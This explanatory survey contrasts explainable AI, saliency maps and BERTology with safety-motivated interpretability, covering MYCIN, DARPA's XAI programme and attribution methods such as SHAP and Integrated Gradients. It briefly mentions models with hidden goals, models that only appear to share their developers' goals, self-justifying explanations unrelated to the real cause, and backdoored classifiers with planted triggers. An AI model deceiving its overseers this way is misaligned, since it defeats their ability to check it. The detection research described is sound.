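# Explainable AI, saliency maps and BERTology: interpretability research outside AI safety

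## Three research traditions and the safety work they are compared with

Interpretability research tries to understand what a trained AI model has learned and why it produces its outputs. It is needed because nobody writes the rules that a modern model follows. Engineers choose a neural network's layout and a training procedure, and training then sets millions or billions of unlabelled numbers inside the network. A bank's developers can read every one of these numbers and still not know why the network turned down a particular loan.

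Much recent interpretability research comes from people who worry that advanced AI systems could deceive or harm the people who run them. Three other lines of research began for different reasons: explainable AI, saliency maps and BERTology, which studies language models. They share methods. Saliency maps, for example, are a common tool of explainable AI. But their researchers wrote for different readers and so came to accept different kinds of evidence.

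### The three traditions

Explainable AI (XAI) develops explanations of AI decisions for people who build, use, regulate or are affected by AI systems. The abbreviation dates from 2004, according to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), but the field took shape only after DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched a programme under that name in 2016. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, covered roughly 400 contributions and found that interest took off from 2017. They defined explainability relative to an audience, since an explanation that satisfies a data scientist may be useless to a patient. XAI papers appear at machine-learning conferences and at human–computer interaction venues, where experiments with users are more common. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) counted publications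 since 2015 and found that "explainable AI" clearly outnumbered "interpretable AI" and "trustworthy AI".

Saliency maps come from computer vision. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained a network on 1.2 million photographs to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. They wanted to rank the pixels in a photograph by their influence on the network's score for a given kind of object. The ranking, drawn as a picture, is a saliency map. It is a special case of feature attribution, which gives each part of any input (a pixel, a word, a patient's age) a number for how much it contributed to the output. The first readers were researchers who built image classifiers, and the method dominated interpretability for some years. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, write that around 2020 most machine learning was image classification and most interpretability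 work was on saliency.

BERTology takes its name from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT fills in missing words, and researchers who adapted it to other tasks got record results on many language benchmarks without knowing why it worked so well. The people who investigated it were mostly specialists in natural language processing (NLP), some with a background in linguistics. They wanted to know what BERT encodes about grammar, meaning and the world, and where in the network it does so. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveyed more than 150 studies. The field's own workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018, and the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics added an interpretability track in 2020. Similar work on older kinds of network goes back to about 2016. BERT is now small and dated, but researchers still use the methods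 they applied to it.

The balance of research has since shifted. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to sort 617 explainability papers from the three leading machine-learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. About 31% dealt with methods that look for human-understandable concepts inside a model, 19% with mechanistic interpretability (the search for a model's internal computations) and 18% with feature attribution and saliency maps. Some papers fell into more than one category. Feature attribution appears more common in practice than in these papers, as 24 of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed had used it.

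### Tokens, layers, activations and weights

In the sentence "The dogs behind the fence ___ asleep", BERT should fill the blank with "are". The verb has to agree with the plural subject "dogs", even though the nearest noun is the singular "fence".

BERT cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers (768 of them in the smaller of the two original versions). Twelve layers then rewrite each token's list in turn, drawing on the lists of the other tokens. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. After the last layer, BERT uses the list at the blank to score every word in its vocabulary, and "are" should score higher than "is".

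Each layer has twelve attention heads, through which tokens influence one another. To update the blank, a head compares it with every token in the sentence and gives each token an attention weight; the weights are positive and add up to 1. Suppose one head gives 0.7 to "dogs", 0.2 to "fence" and 0.1 to everything else together. The head then mixes information from the tokens in those proportions, so most of what it passes to the blank comes from "dogs". Rogers and colleagues caution that the pattern in a single head shows only part of how the network reaches its answer, because the network combines the results of all twelve heads and transforms them further, layer after layer. The 0.7 alone therefore doesn't show how important "dogs" is to the answer.

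Attention weights change with every sentence, whereas the network's own weights are fixed numbers that training sets. These start out random, and training adjusts them until the network fills blanks well. A network whose weights are still random also computes activations, produces attention weights that add up to 1, and gives "are" a score. So a researcher can draw a saliency map for it or look for grammar in its activations and get a result, although the network has learned nothing. Running the same analysis on such a network gives the untrained baseline. Anything that also shows up in this baseline is not evidence of what the network learned in training.

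Different researchers would study the sentence about the dogs in different ways. Someone building a grammar checker in the XAI tradition wants to tell a writer, in words the writer can use, why the program marked "is" as a mistake. A saliency researcher computes how much each word contributed to the score of "are", hoping to find a high number for "dogs" and a low one for "fence". A BERTologist might train a probe, a small classifier that predicts singular or plural from the activations at some layer. A mechanistic researcher tries to trace which heads carry the plural from "dogs" to the blank, and may switch them off to see whether "is" then scores higher than "are". To a safety researcher, subject-verb agreement is at most a practice case for harder targets, such as a model that knowingly gives false answers.

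### What an explanation is for, and how to judge one

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) found that papers used the word "interpretability" for several aims that do not always fit together: trust in a model, clues about causes in the world, confidence that a model will hold up under new conditions, useful information for human decision-makers, and fairness. In one of Lipton's examples, a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk. This was correct in the data, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment, but a hospital that used the model to decide who needed treatment would have withheld the care that kept them alive. Lipton argues that people ask for interpretations in cases like this, when a good test score leaves out something that matters in use.

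A decade later, the aims are still just as scattered. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 59% of respondents wanted to understand patterns in data, 59% to increase trust and 53% to debug a model, while only 9% mentioned complying with regulations. Many named more than one goal. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) complain in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that researchers pursue incompatible goals under one name.

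Lipton also separated transparency from post-hoc explanation. In his strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person could work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time. A short decision tree meets this standard but a weighted sum of thousands of inputs does not, so he doubted that simple kinds of model are always easier to interpret than neural networks. A post-hoc explanation is given after the fact and may not show how the model works. It can be a sentence, a saliency map or a list of similar past cases. People's accounts of their own decisions are also post-hoc, and Lipton pointed to college admissions, where talk of "leadership" has often hidden discrimination. Developers who tune explanations until people like them could, on purpose or not, automate the same kind of misleading account.

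*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computes. An explanation can have either without the other. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, may be worse off than a judge who sees no explanation.

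Their most useful argument is a thought experiment about a program that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answers. The program highlights random nouns and verbs when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with the model's reasons. Better decisions by users therefore show that an explanation is useful, but not whether it is faithful.

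Testing faithfulness directly is hard because nobody has an agreed definition of a model's "reasoning". Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rest on three assumptions, none of which they endorse outright:

- Two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way.
- A model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs reasons similarly in both cases.
- Some parts of an input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

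A critic can use any of these to find a counterexample to almost every method. An explanation simplifies the model, so it must be wrong somewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that researchers should stop looking for a perfect method and measure how faithful a method is for a given task or kind of input.

How to involve people in the testing is a separate matter, and here the usual reference is Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, who described three levels of evaluation:

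- **Real users on real tasks** (application-grounded). Doctors diagnose patients with and without the explanation, say, and the researcher checks whether they do better. A good study also compares the machine's explanation with one that a human wrote.
- **People on simplified tasks** (human-grounded). Volunteers without special training choose the better of two explanations, or see an input with its explanation and predict the model's output. This is cheaper and allows larger samples.
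- **No people at all** (functionally-grounded). The researcher measures a stand-in for quality, such as how few features an explanation uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model or explanation in question.

Their scheme ranks evaluation with real users highest, which seems right for the goals of explainable AI. Jacovi and Goldberg reverse the order for faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation matches the model. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking, since people who understood the model would not need the explanation. Both positions accept an exercise in which people predict the model's output, and Jacovi and Goldberg count it as one way to measure faithfulness. It tests what people can do with the explanation rather than their opinion of it. For someone searching a model for hidden goals,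 faithfulness has to come first, because a convincing but false account of a dangerous model would be worse than none.

### Where "mechanistic interpretability" came from

In March 2020 a group at OpenAI began a series of articles on circuits, sets of connected components inside a network that together carry out some behaviour. The first article, *Zoom In* by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, proposed that researchers could find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between its neurons. The group studied networks that classify images. Chris Olah coined the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" for this work, and later explained that he wanted to distinguish it from saliency maps. Saliency maps had put off one senior colleague at Google so thoroughly that the colleague told him all interpretability was "bullshit".

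Olah and others then moved to Anthropic, a safety-focused AI company, and turned to language. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analysed transformers, the type of network behind BERT and today's chatbots. NLP researchers had already been studying attention heads, single neurons and probes for years, and some of them were annoyed to see newcomers rediscover their results. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from NLP, think that the two groups differed far more in culture than in method. Many of the newcomers had come to the field through arguments that AI threatens human survival, and until the middle of 2023 they mostly published on blogs and internet forums.

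The term "mechanistic interpretability" has since come to be used more loosely. Saphra and Wiegreffe count four meanings, from a strict one that requires a causal account of the steps between input and output to a loose one that covers all interpretability research. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define the field partly by its aim of fully reverse-engineering networks and partly by its safety motive. It helps to distinguish the two, because a researcher can trace a circuit out of curiosity and a safety team can use an ordinary probe.

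Interpretability research is safety-motivated when its purpose is to find or rule out dangerous properties of a model. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that the main reason to look inside a model is that safety measures based on behaviour can fail if the model only appears to share its developers' goals. Their survey aims to determine whether understanding a model actually makes it safer.

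| | Audience | Question | Usual object of study | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | Users, affected people, engineers, managers, regulators | Why did the system reach this decision, in terms this audience can follow? | Single decisions of a system in use, such as a diagnosis or a credit score | People understand the decision, trust it to the right degree, or act better on it |
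| Saliency maps | Researchers and engineers who build image classifiers | Which parts of this input most influenced the output? | One image and the network's score for one class | The map marks the pixels on which the output really depends |
| BERTology | NLP researchers and linguists | What does the model encode about language, and where? | Activations, attention weights and fill-in-the-blank answers of BERT and its relatives | A linguistic property shows up in the model, beyond what a baseline would give |
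| Safety-motivated interpretability | AI developers, safety researchers, outside evaluators | Does the model have dangerous properties, such as hidden goals or deception? | Internal computations of large language models | The work exposes a dangerous property, or gives good grounds for ruling one out |

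## What doctors, engineers and users have asked of explanations

Doctors and programmers wanted explanations from AI systems long before neural networks became common. In the 1970s a group at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections and the drugs to treat them, and spent years working out what the program should display to a doctor who questioned its advice. Their accounts, and later surveys and interviews, are good evidence of what people want from explanations and how they use them, but cannot establish that the explanations were accurate or improved anyone's decisions.

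### MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands

MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies rules its builders gather from human specialists. Each rule had the form "if these conditions hold, then there is evidence for this conclusion", with a number up to 1 for the strength of the evidence. The program worked backwards from its goal. To identify the organism behind an infection, it looked for rules that could name one, then for rules that could determine whether the conditions of those rules held, and so on. When it needed a fact that no rule could supply, it prompted the doctor to enter it.

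*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asked, as question 15, whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the doctor typed WHY. MYCIN then displayed, in English, the rule it was trying to apply, Rule 037. Three of the rule's conditions were already met, because the organism was gram-negative (the result of a staining test), rod-shaped, and able to live with or without oxygen. If the patient had also caught the infection outside hospital, there was evidence of strength 0.8 that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

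When the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN moved up a level in its reasoning. It needed the family to identify the organism, and it displayed Rule 003, which makes that step. HOW went down a level, to the source of a condition. When the doctor typed HOW with the number of the condition about oxygen, MYCIN cited Rule 027, which had produced that conclusion. For the staining result, it replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question where the doctor had entered it.

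MYCIN could do this because it recorded each consultation as a tree of goals, with the rules it had tried for each goal. It answered WHY questions by moving up the tree and HOW questions by moving down. After a consultation, doctors could also ask about things the program had not done. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983) gives the example of a user who asked whether MYCIN had considered steroids. MYCIN replied that Rule 543 could have used whether the patient was taking steroids, but that the patient was already known not to be. In response to a further HOW question, it cited Rule 395, which had ruled steroids out.

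These explanations were almost guaranteed to be faithful, because MYCIN translated the rules it ran into English. That also made them useful to programmers. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the commands grew out of a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's builders, had added a RULE command that displayed the current rule in LISP, the system's programming language. At its weekly meetings, the team realised that a doctor might find the same rule helpful in English. Randall Davis later turned RULE into WHY and added HOW.

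Clancey (2019) recalled that MYCIN's builders kept using its explanation facility every day to refine the system's models of diseases. Builders develop an expert system by adding rules, and when it reaches a wrong conclusion, they have to find the rule at fault. Displaying the chain of rules that led to the conclusion narrows the search. A doctor treating a patient wants to know whether the advice is sound.

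### What a trace of rules leaves out

Clancey ran into this difference when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, using a tutoring program called GUIDON. One rule said not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a child under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN did not include this reason because it could apply the rule without it. The program could therefore show students which rule it had used, but not why they should believe it. When Clancey's group asked doctors to justify rules they followed, many also could not, or gave slow and tentative answers.

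The order of MYCIN's questions was even harder to explain. A student might ask why the program considered one kind of meningitis before another. MYCIN tried its rules in numerical order, so the true answer was often that somebody had entered one rule before the other, which teaches a student nothing about diagnosis.

Clancey also describes the opposite case, in which a false explanation leads students to the right conclusion. Medical students learned that bacteria "eat glucose", which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited the explanation, but it still works as a memory aid, much like the highlighted punctuation in Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment, which is also false but leads to the right conclusion.

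William Swartout found the same gap in the Digitalis Advisor, a program from MIT that set doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slight excess. In the spring of 1979 he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, sorted their questions into three kinds:

- How did the program calculate something?
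- Why was its advice reasonable?
- What did one of the program's own questions mean? For example, one participant was unsure whether kidney function counts as "stable" if it is steadily abnormal.

Swartout did not formally analyze these trials, so they show which questions came up but not how common each was. The existing program could answer only the "how" questions. If a patient had too much calcium in the blood, it reported that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75. It did not report that calcium makes digitalis more dangerous, because its code did not represent that fact. It also listed bookkeeping steps that meant nothing to a doctor.

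Swartout compared such a program to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. His system, XPLAIN, wrote the advisor's code from facts he supplied about the heart and general principles, such as giving less of a drug when something in the patient makes it more dangerous. It also kept a record of how each step followed. When a doctor asked why the new advisor needed the potassium level, it could answer that low potassium and digitalis both disturb the heart's own pacemaking and together can cause a dangerous rhythm, so it would lower the dose if potassium was low. XPLAIN still could not answer the third kind of question, about what the program's own questions meant.

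XPLAIN relied on reasons that people already had and could write down. For the weights of a neural network, nobody has such reasons.

### What doctors said they wanted

For *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), Teach and Shortliffe surveyed 146 doctors about computers in medicine. Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing. The rest worked at Stanford's medical school or practised nearby; the researchers wrote to 149 of these doctors, and 61 (41%) replied. The questionnaire asked which of eight uses of computers in medicine the doctors would accept. It also had 17 statements about how advice-giving programs would affect medicine, and 15 about what such programs should be able to do. The doctors' answers to these 15 gave each ability a score from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

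Doctors rated a program's ability to explain its diagnoses and treatment decisions highest, with an average of 1.42, and they also differed least about it. Portability came second, at 1.14. The statement that a program should never make a wrong diagnosis scored −0.45, so doctors did not insist on perfection. These ratings make sense together because doctors are responsible for what happens to the patient. A doctor who can see the reasons for a recommendation has a chance of catching a mistake, and so can work with a program that sometimes makes one.

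The course raised the doctors' average score for all 15 abilities from 0.44 to 0.72 but did not change the order of the abilities. Only half of the participants filled in the second questionnaire.

Teach and Shortliffe's conclusion that doctors would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate it was, goes somewhat further than their data support. The doctors rated abilities one at a time, and nobody had to choose between an accurate program without explanations and a less accurate one with them. The sample was also almost entirely academic or tied to Stanford. In a footnote they admit that they cannot generalise with certainty to the whole country, but in their recommendations they see no reason to expect a national survey to differ much. The safest conclusion is that in about 1980 these doctors rated explanation highest among the abilities they were asked about.

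### DARPA's programme

DARPA made the user's needs the official goal of its XAI programme, which ran from May 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the intended user as someone who depends on an AI system's decisions and has to know when to trust them. Examples include an intelligence analyst who must decide which of a program's alerts to follow up and an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a mission. These users should be able to learn why the system did something, why it did not do something else, when it fails and how to correct it. MYCIN's builders had drawn up a very similar list in 1977.

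The programme divided the work into three problems: producing models that are easier to explain, designing interfaces to present the explanations, and understanding the psychology of explanation. Eleven teams from universities and companies worked on both technical problems. A separate team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, worked on the psychology, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

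DARPA expected the technical teams to use one of three strategies. They could change a deep neural network so that it learned features people can understand, use a model with a readable structure, or treat a finished model as a black box and build a simpler approximation of it from its inputs and outputs. One team, at Raytheon BBN, matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that its system could cite these as the reason it classified a picture as a bicycle. The strategies reflected a belief that the most accurate models tend to be the hardest to explain. Gunning and Aha call the well-known graph of this trade-off "notional", because it does not plot measurements.

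Each team had to test its system on people who used it for a task, under four conditions:

| Condition | What the user worked with |
|---|---|
| Without explanation | The new system, with its explanations hidden |
| With explanation | The new system, with an explanation for every decision |
| Partial explanation | The new system, with parts of the explanations removed to see which parts mattered |
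| Control | The best existing system that could not explain its decisions |

The psychology team supplied the measures, which covered the quality of the explanation, users' satisfaction with it, their understanding of the system, their task performance, and whether they trusted the system when it deserved trust. Understanding included whether users could predict what the system would do in new situations, which Jacovi and Goldberg accept as one test of faithfulness.

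About 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies, according to Turek's DARPA slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. About 10,800 of them worked through the experiments unsupervised, many online. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave only decisions, but their performance improved only when the task was hard enough for an explanation to be useful. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and they could make performance worse when they took too much effort to interpret. In work on self-driving cars, letting people give the system advice raised their trust significantly more than explanations alone. Turek gives no sizes for these effects, so the slides are useful as a summary of what the programme learned, but not as evidence to weigh against other experiments.

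Two of the projects come closer to questions about the model itself. Researchers at Rutgers and GE Healthcare explained a program that looks for collapsed lungs by showing radiologists well-chosen examples from its training data. The radiologists became better at predicting the program's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. They had evidently learned something about the program, although that is not the same as improving a diagnosis. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon worked on "poisoned" image classifiers, which give wrong answers when they encounter a hidden trigger planted by an attacker. As of September 2020, a person using their tool detected such classifiers better than automated systems did alone. This result is the closest of the programme's to what safety researchers want, because the tool helped to expose a dangerous property that someone had deliberately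 hidden.

Clancey had by then joined the programme's psychology team, whose publications he lists in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*. In 2019 he criticised the programme's first phase for leaving out the circumstances in which people use explanations. He argued that an operator with seconds to act and a planner with weeks need different things, so designers cannot simply attach an explanation module to a finished system. He added that no such module would have prevented the Boeing 737 Max crashes.

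### What practitioners use

DARPA designed its programme around analysts and operators, but many of the people who work with explanations every day are engineers and data scientists. Like MYCIN's builders, they often want to debug a model, a common aim in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini noted that the academic literature had grown quickly but little was known about how practitioners saw the subject.

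*Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) examined how data scientists use two popular tools. One was a software package for generalised additive models, which add up a separate effect for each input so that a person can inspect each effect. The other was SHAP, a feature-attribution tool that works on almost any kind of model. The researchers interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, watched eleven others try to uncover such problems with the tools, and surveyed 197 more. According to Jude's (2020) summary of the study, data scientists tended to over-trust the tools. This is worrying because they were trained people using the tools for their intended purpose. If experts trust a tool more than they should, its wide use is little evidence that its output is right.

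Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, studied published research instead of asking people. They retrieved more than 14,000 papers and used a language model to pick out about 2,000 on the interpretability of language-processing systems. The model also labelled the method in each paper, and its labels agreed with those of human experts more than 90% of the time.

Calderon and Reichart found that people who build language models and people who only use them want different things. Users outside natural language processing showed less interest in a model's internal components, which their fields rarely studied. They preferred general-purpose tools such as SHAP and LIME (another feature-attribution method), and Calderon and Reichart think this is probably because the software is easy to use. A doctor may want to know why a model made a prediction about one patient, while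 a scientist may want to know what patterns it has found overall. The count only covers people who publish papers, so it includes what medical researchers chose but not what patients would have wanted.

Large language models changed these habits. The number of papers doubled, and many more used explanations in ordinary language, often text that the model itself writes to justify its answer. Nearly half of the papers outside natural language processing now used such explanations. They come closest so far to what the doctors at Stanford asked for, a program that explains its decisions in words they can follow. But MYCIN translated the rules it had applied into sentences, while a language model can write a convincing reason that had no part in producing its answer.

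## How feature attribution works and what can be proved about it

SHAP and LIME, the tools that Calderon and Reichart found users outside natural language processing prefer, are feature-attribution methods, which give each part of the input a number rather than giving reasons in words. A formula defines each method exactly, so researchers can work out what the numbers mean, and they have proved theorems for and against these methods.

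### Gradients and saturation

Simonyan and colleagues derived their saliency map from the simplest case, a linear model. There the score of a class is S(I) = w·I + b, a weighted sum of the pixels of image I plus a constant, and the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near any one image I₀ a linear function approximates it. The weights of that function are the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when one pixel changes slightly and the others stay the same:

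w = ∂S/∂I, computed at I₀

The saliency map shows the absolute value of w at each pixel. Each pixel in a colour image has three values, so the map shows the largest of their absolute values. Computing the map takes one backward pass, a calculation from the output back to the input that is also used in training.

A gradient can be zero for a feature that matters a great deal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. This is called saturation, because the function has become flat and small changes in x no longer affect the output.

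One early remedy was to multiply the gradient by the input, xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. In a linear model, this product is the weight times the value, which is exactly what the feature adds to the score. But at x = 2, where the gradient is 0, the product is still 0. It is also 0 for any feature whose value is 0, such as a black pixel, no matter how much the network depends on that pixel being black.

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and adds up the gradients on the way:

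IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with baseline 0, the path is x = 2α. The gradient is 1 for the half of the path where x is below 1 and 0 after that, so the integral is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1. This equals the change in output, f(2) − f(0). For a real network, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the path approximates the integral to within 5%. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a black image as the baseline for photographs and all-zero word vectors for text.

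### Methods that make clearer pictures

Plain gradient maps are also noisy, with speckles scattered over the image. Guided Backpropagation, which *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced, cleans them up by changing the backward pass. Many image networks contain ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. In the ordinary backward pass, a ReLU unit lets the gradient from the layer above through if the unit's own input was positive, and blocks it otherwise. An older method, DeconvNet, ignores the unit's input and blocks the gradient if the gradient is negative. Guided Backpropagation blocks it in both cases:

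| Unit's input | Gradient from above | Plain gradient | DeconvNet | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pictures are much sharper, but what they show is no longer the gradient of anything the network computes.

SmoothGrad (2017) adds random noise to N copies of the image, computes a map g for each copy, and averages the maps, giving (1/N) Σ g(x + noise). It doesn't change the backward pass. It can be applied on top of any other method, so it inherits that method's faults.

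Grad-CAM, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016, trades detail for a clearer link to one class. A convolutional layer, the main building block of image networks, produces many grids of activations Aᵏ, and each grid is high wherever some pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get one weight αₖ per grid, then adds up the weighted grids and drops negative values:

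map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Grad-CAM usually uses the last convolutional layer, whose grids are often only 7 or 14 cells wide, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The map can therefore show roughly which region supported the network's "dog" score, but not which pixels.

### LIME and Shapley values

All the methods so far need access to the inside of a network. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wanted a method for any classifier, and one that reports on things people recognise, such as words or patches of an image. LIME takes an image, divides it into patches, and makes thousands of copies with random patches greyed out. It runs the classifier on every copy and then fits a simple weighted sum g to the classifier's outputs f. Copies close to the original count for more:

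minimise Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here z is an altered copy, z′ is the list of patches kept in it, D is its distance from the original x, and Ω limits how many patches the explanation may use. The weights in g are the attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits. No choice of patches can explain a classifier that labels an image "retro" because of its sepia tint, and a weighted sum may not describe a classifier at all if it is strongly non-linear even close to the original. A user can detect the second problem by measuring how well g fits.

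The distance function and the width σ in LIME are matters of judgement, and different choices give different explanations. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, thought that game theory could replace the judgement. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley had worked out a way to divide the winnings of a team among its players. Applied to a model, the players are the M input features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount by which it raises the output when features join one at a time, over every possible order:

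φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S without feature i

Two small functions show what information the average keeps or loses. Each function has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are either on (1) or off (0), and both inputs are off in the baseline.

| Inputs that are on | x₁ AND x₂ | x₁ OR x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
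| Both | 1 | 1 |

Two inputs can be switched on in two orders, and an input's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the output across them. For AND, x₁ adds 0 if it is switched on first and 1 if it is second, so its Shapley value is ½. For OR, it adds 1 if it is first and 0 if it is second, which also averages to ½. The same holds for x₂, so the two functions have identical attributions when both inputs are on, even though switching off x₁ changes the output of AND from 1 to 0 and leaves the output of OR unchanged. Any method that divides the total change of 1 between the inputs and treats interchangeable inputs alike must give each input ½ for both functions.

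Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP defines v(S) as the model's average output over the data when the features in S keep their values. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for large inputs. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression gives Shapley values if its weights π follow a particular formula and the penalty Ω is set to zero. The resulting method, Kernel SHAP, fits the regression to a sample of sets.

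### The axioms and what they were meant to settle

Researchers had tried to test attributions by experiment, for instance by altering the highest-ranked pixels and measuring the drop in the model's score. Sundararajan and colleagues found that every test they could think of could not separate three possible causes of a bad result: unnatural altered images, a badly behaved model, and a bad attribution method. They also doubted that a map should be judged by whether it falls on the object, since a network may legitimately use the leaf to recognise the butterfly on it. So they listed properties that any good method must have and looked for a method that has them all.

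| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the output and the baseline output |
| Sensitivity | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions |
| Dummy | A feature on which the function does not depend gets 0 |
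| Linearity | The attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their attributions |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable features with equal values, and equal baseline values, get equal attributions |

The plain gradient violates sensitivity, as the saturated function shows, and so do DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT satisfy it. LRP starts from the output and divides each neuron's score among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, so input i receives the share wᵢxᵢ / Σwⱼxⱼ. DeepLIFT does much the same with differences from a reference input. But both methods can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function, which violates implementation invariance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that the attributions might then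 carry information about the architecture instead of the features.

Integrated Gradients satisfies every axiom in the table. Sundararajan and colleagues also proved that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only the straight line always respects symmetry. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values combine completeness (which they called local accuracy), zero attribution for absent features, and consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution must not fall. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) repeated the claim and used it to criticize Saabas values, an older method for decision trees that satisfies completeness but follows only one order of the features and so violates consistency.

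Each theorem commits anyone who accepts its axioms to one method, but the two theorems pick different methods, which can give different attributions. For f = min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3, with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives x₁ the full 1 and x₂ nothing, because x₁ is always the smaller along the straight path. Shapley values are ½ each, because neither input alone raises the minimum above 0. Sundararajan and colleagues, who gave this example, conceded that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective" and noted that Shapley's method meets all their axioms once averages over several paths are allowed.

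SHAP's uniqueness also depends on how a missing feature is represented, which the axioms leave open. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish between replacing it with values drawn from the data independently of the other features and replacing it with values drawn conditional on the other features. The two methods agree in general only if the features are independent. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, and the data contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1), equally often. At (1, 1) the output is ½ above its average. The first method gives x₁ the whole ½, which is true to the model, but it runs the model on combinations such as (0, 1) that never occur. The second gives ¼ to each feature, so x₂ gets credit although the model never uses it.

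### Shifted inputs and recovered images

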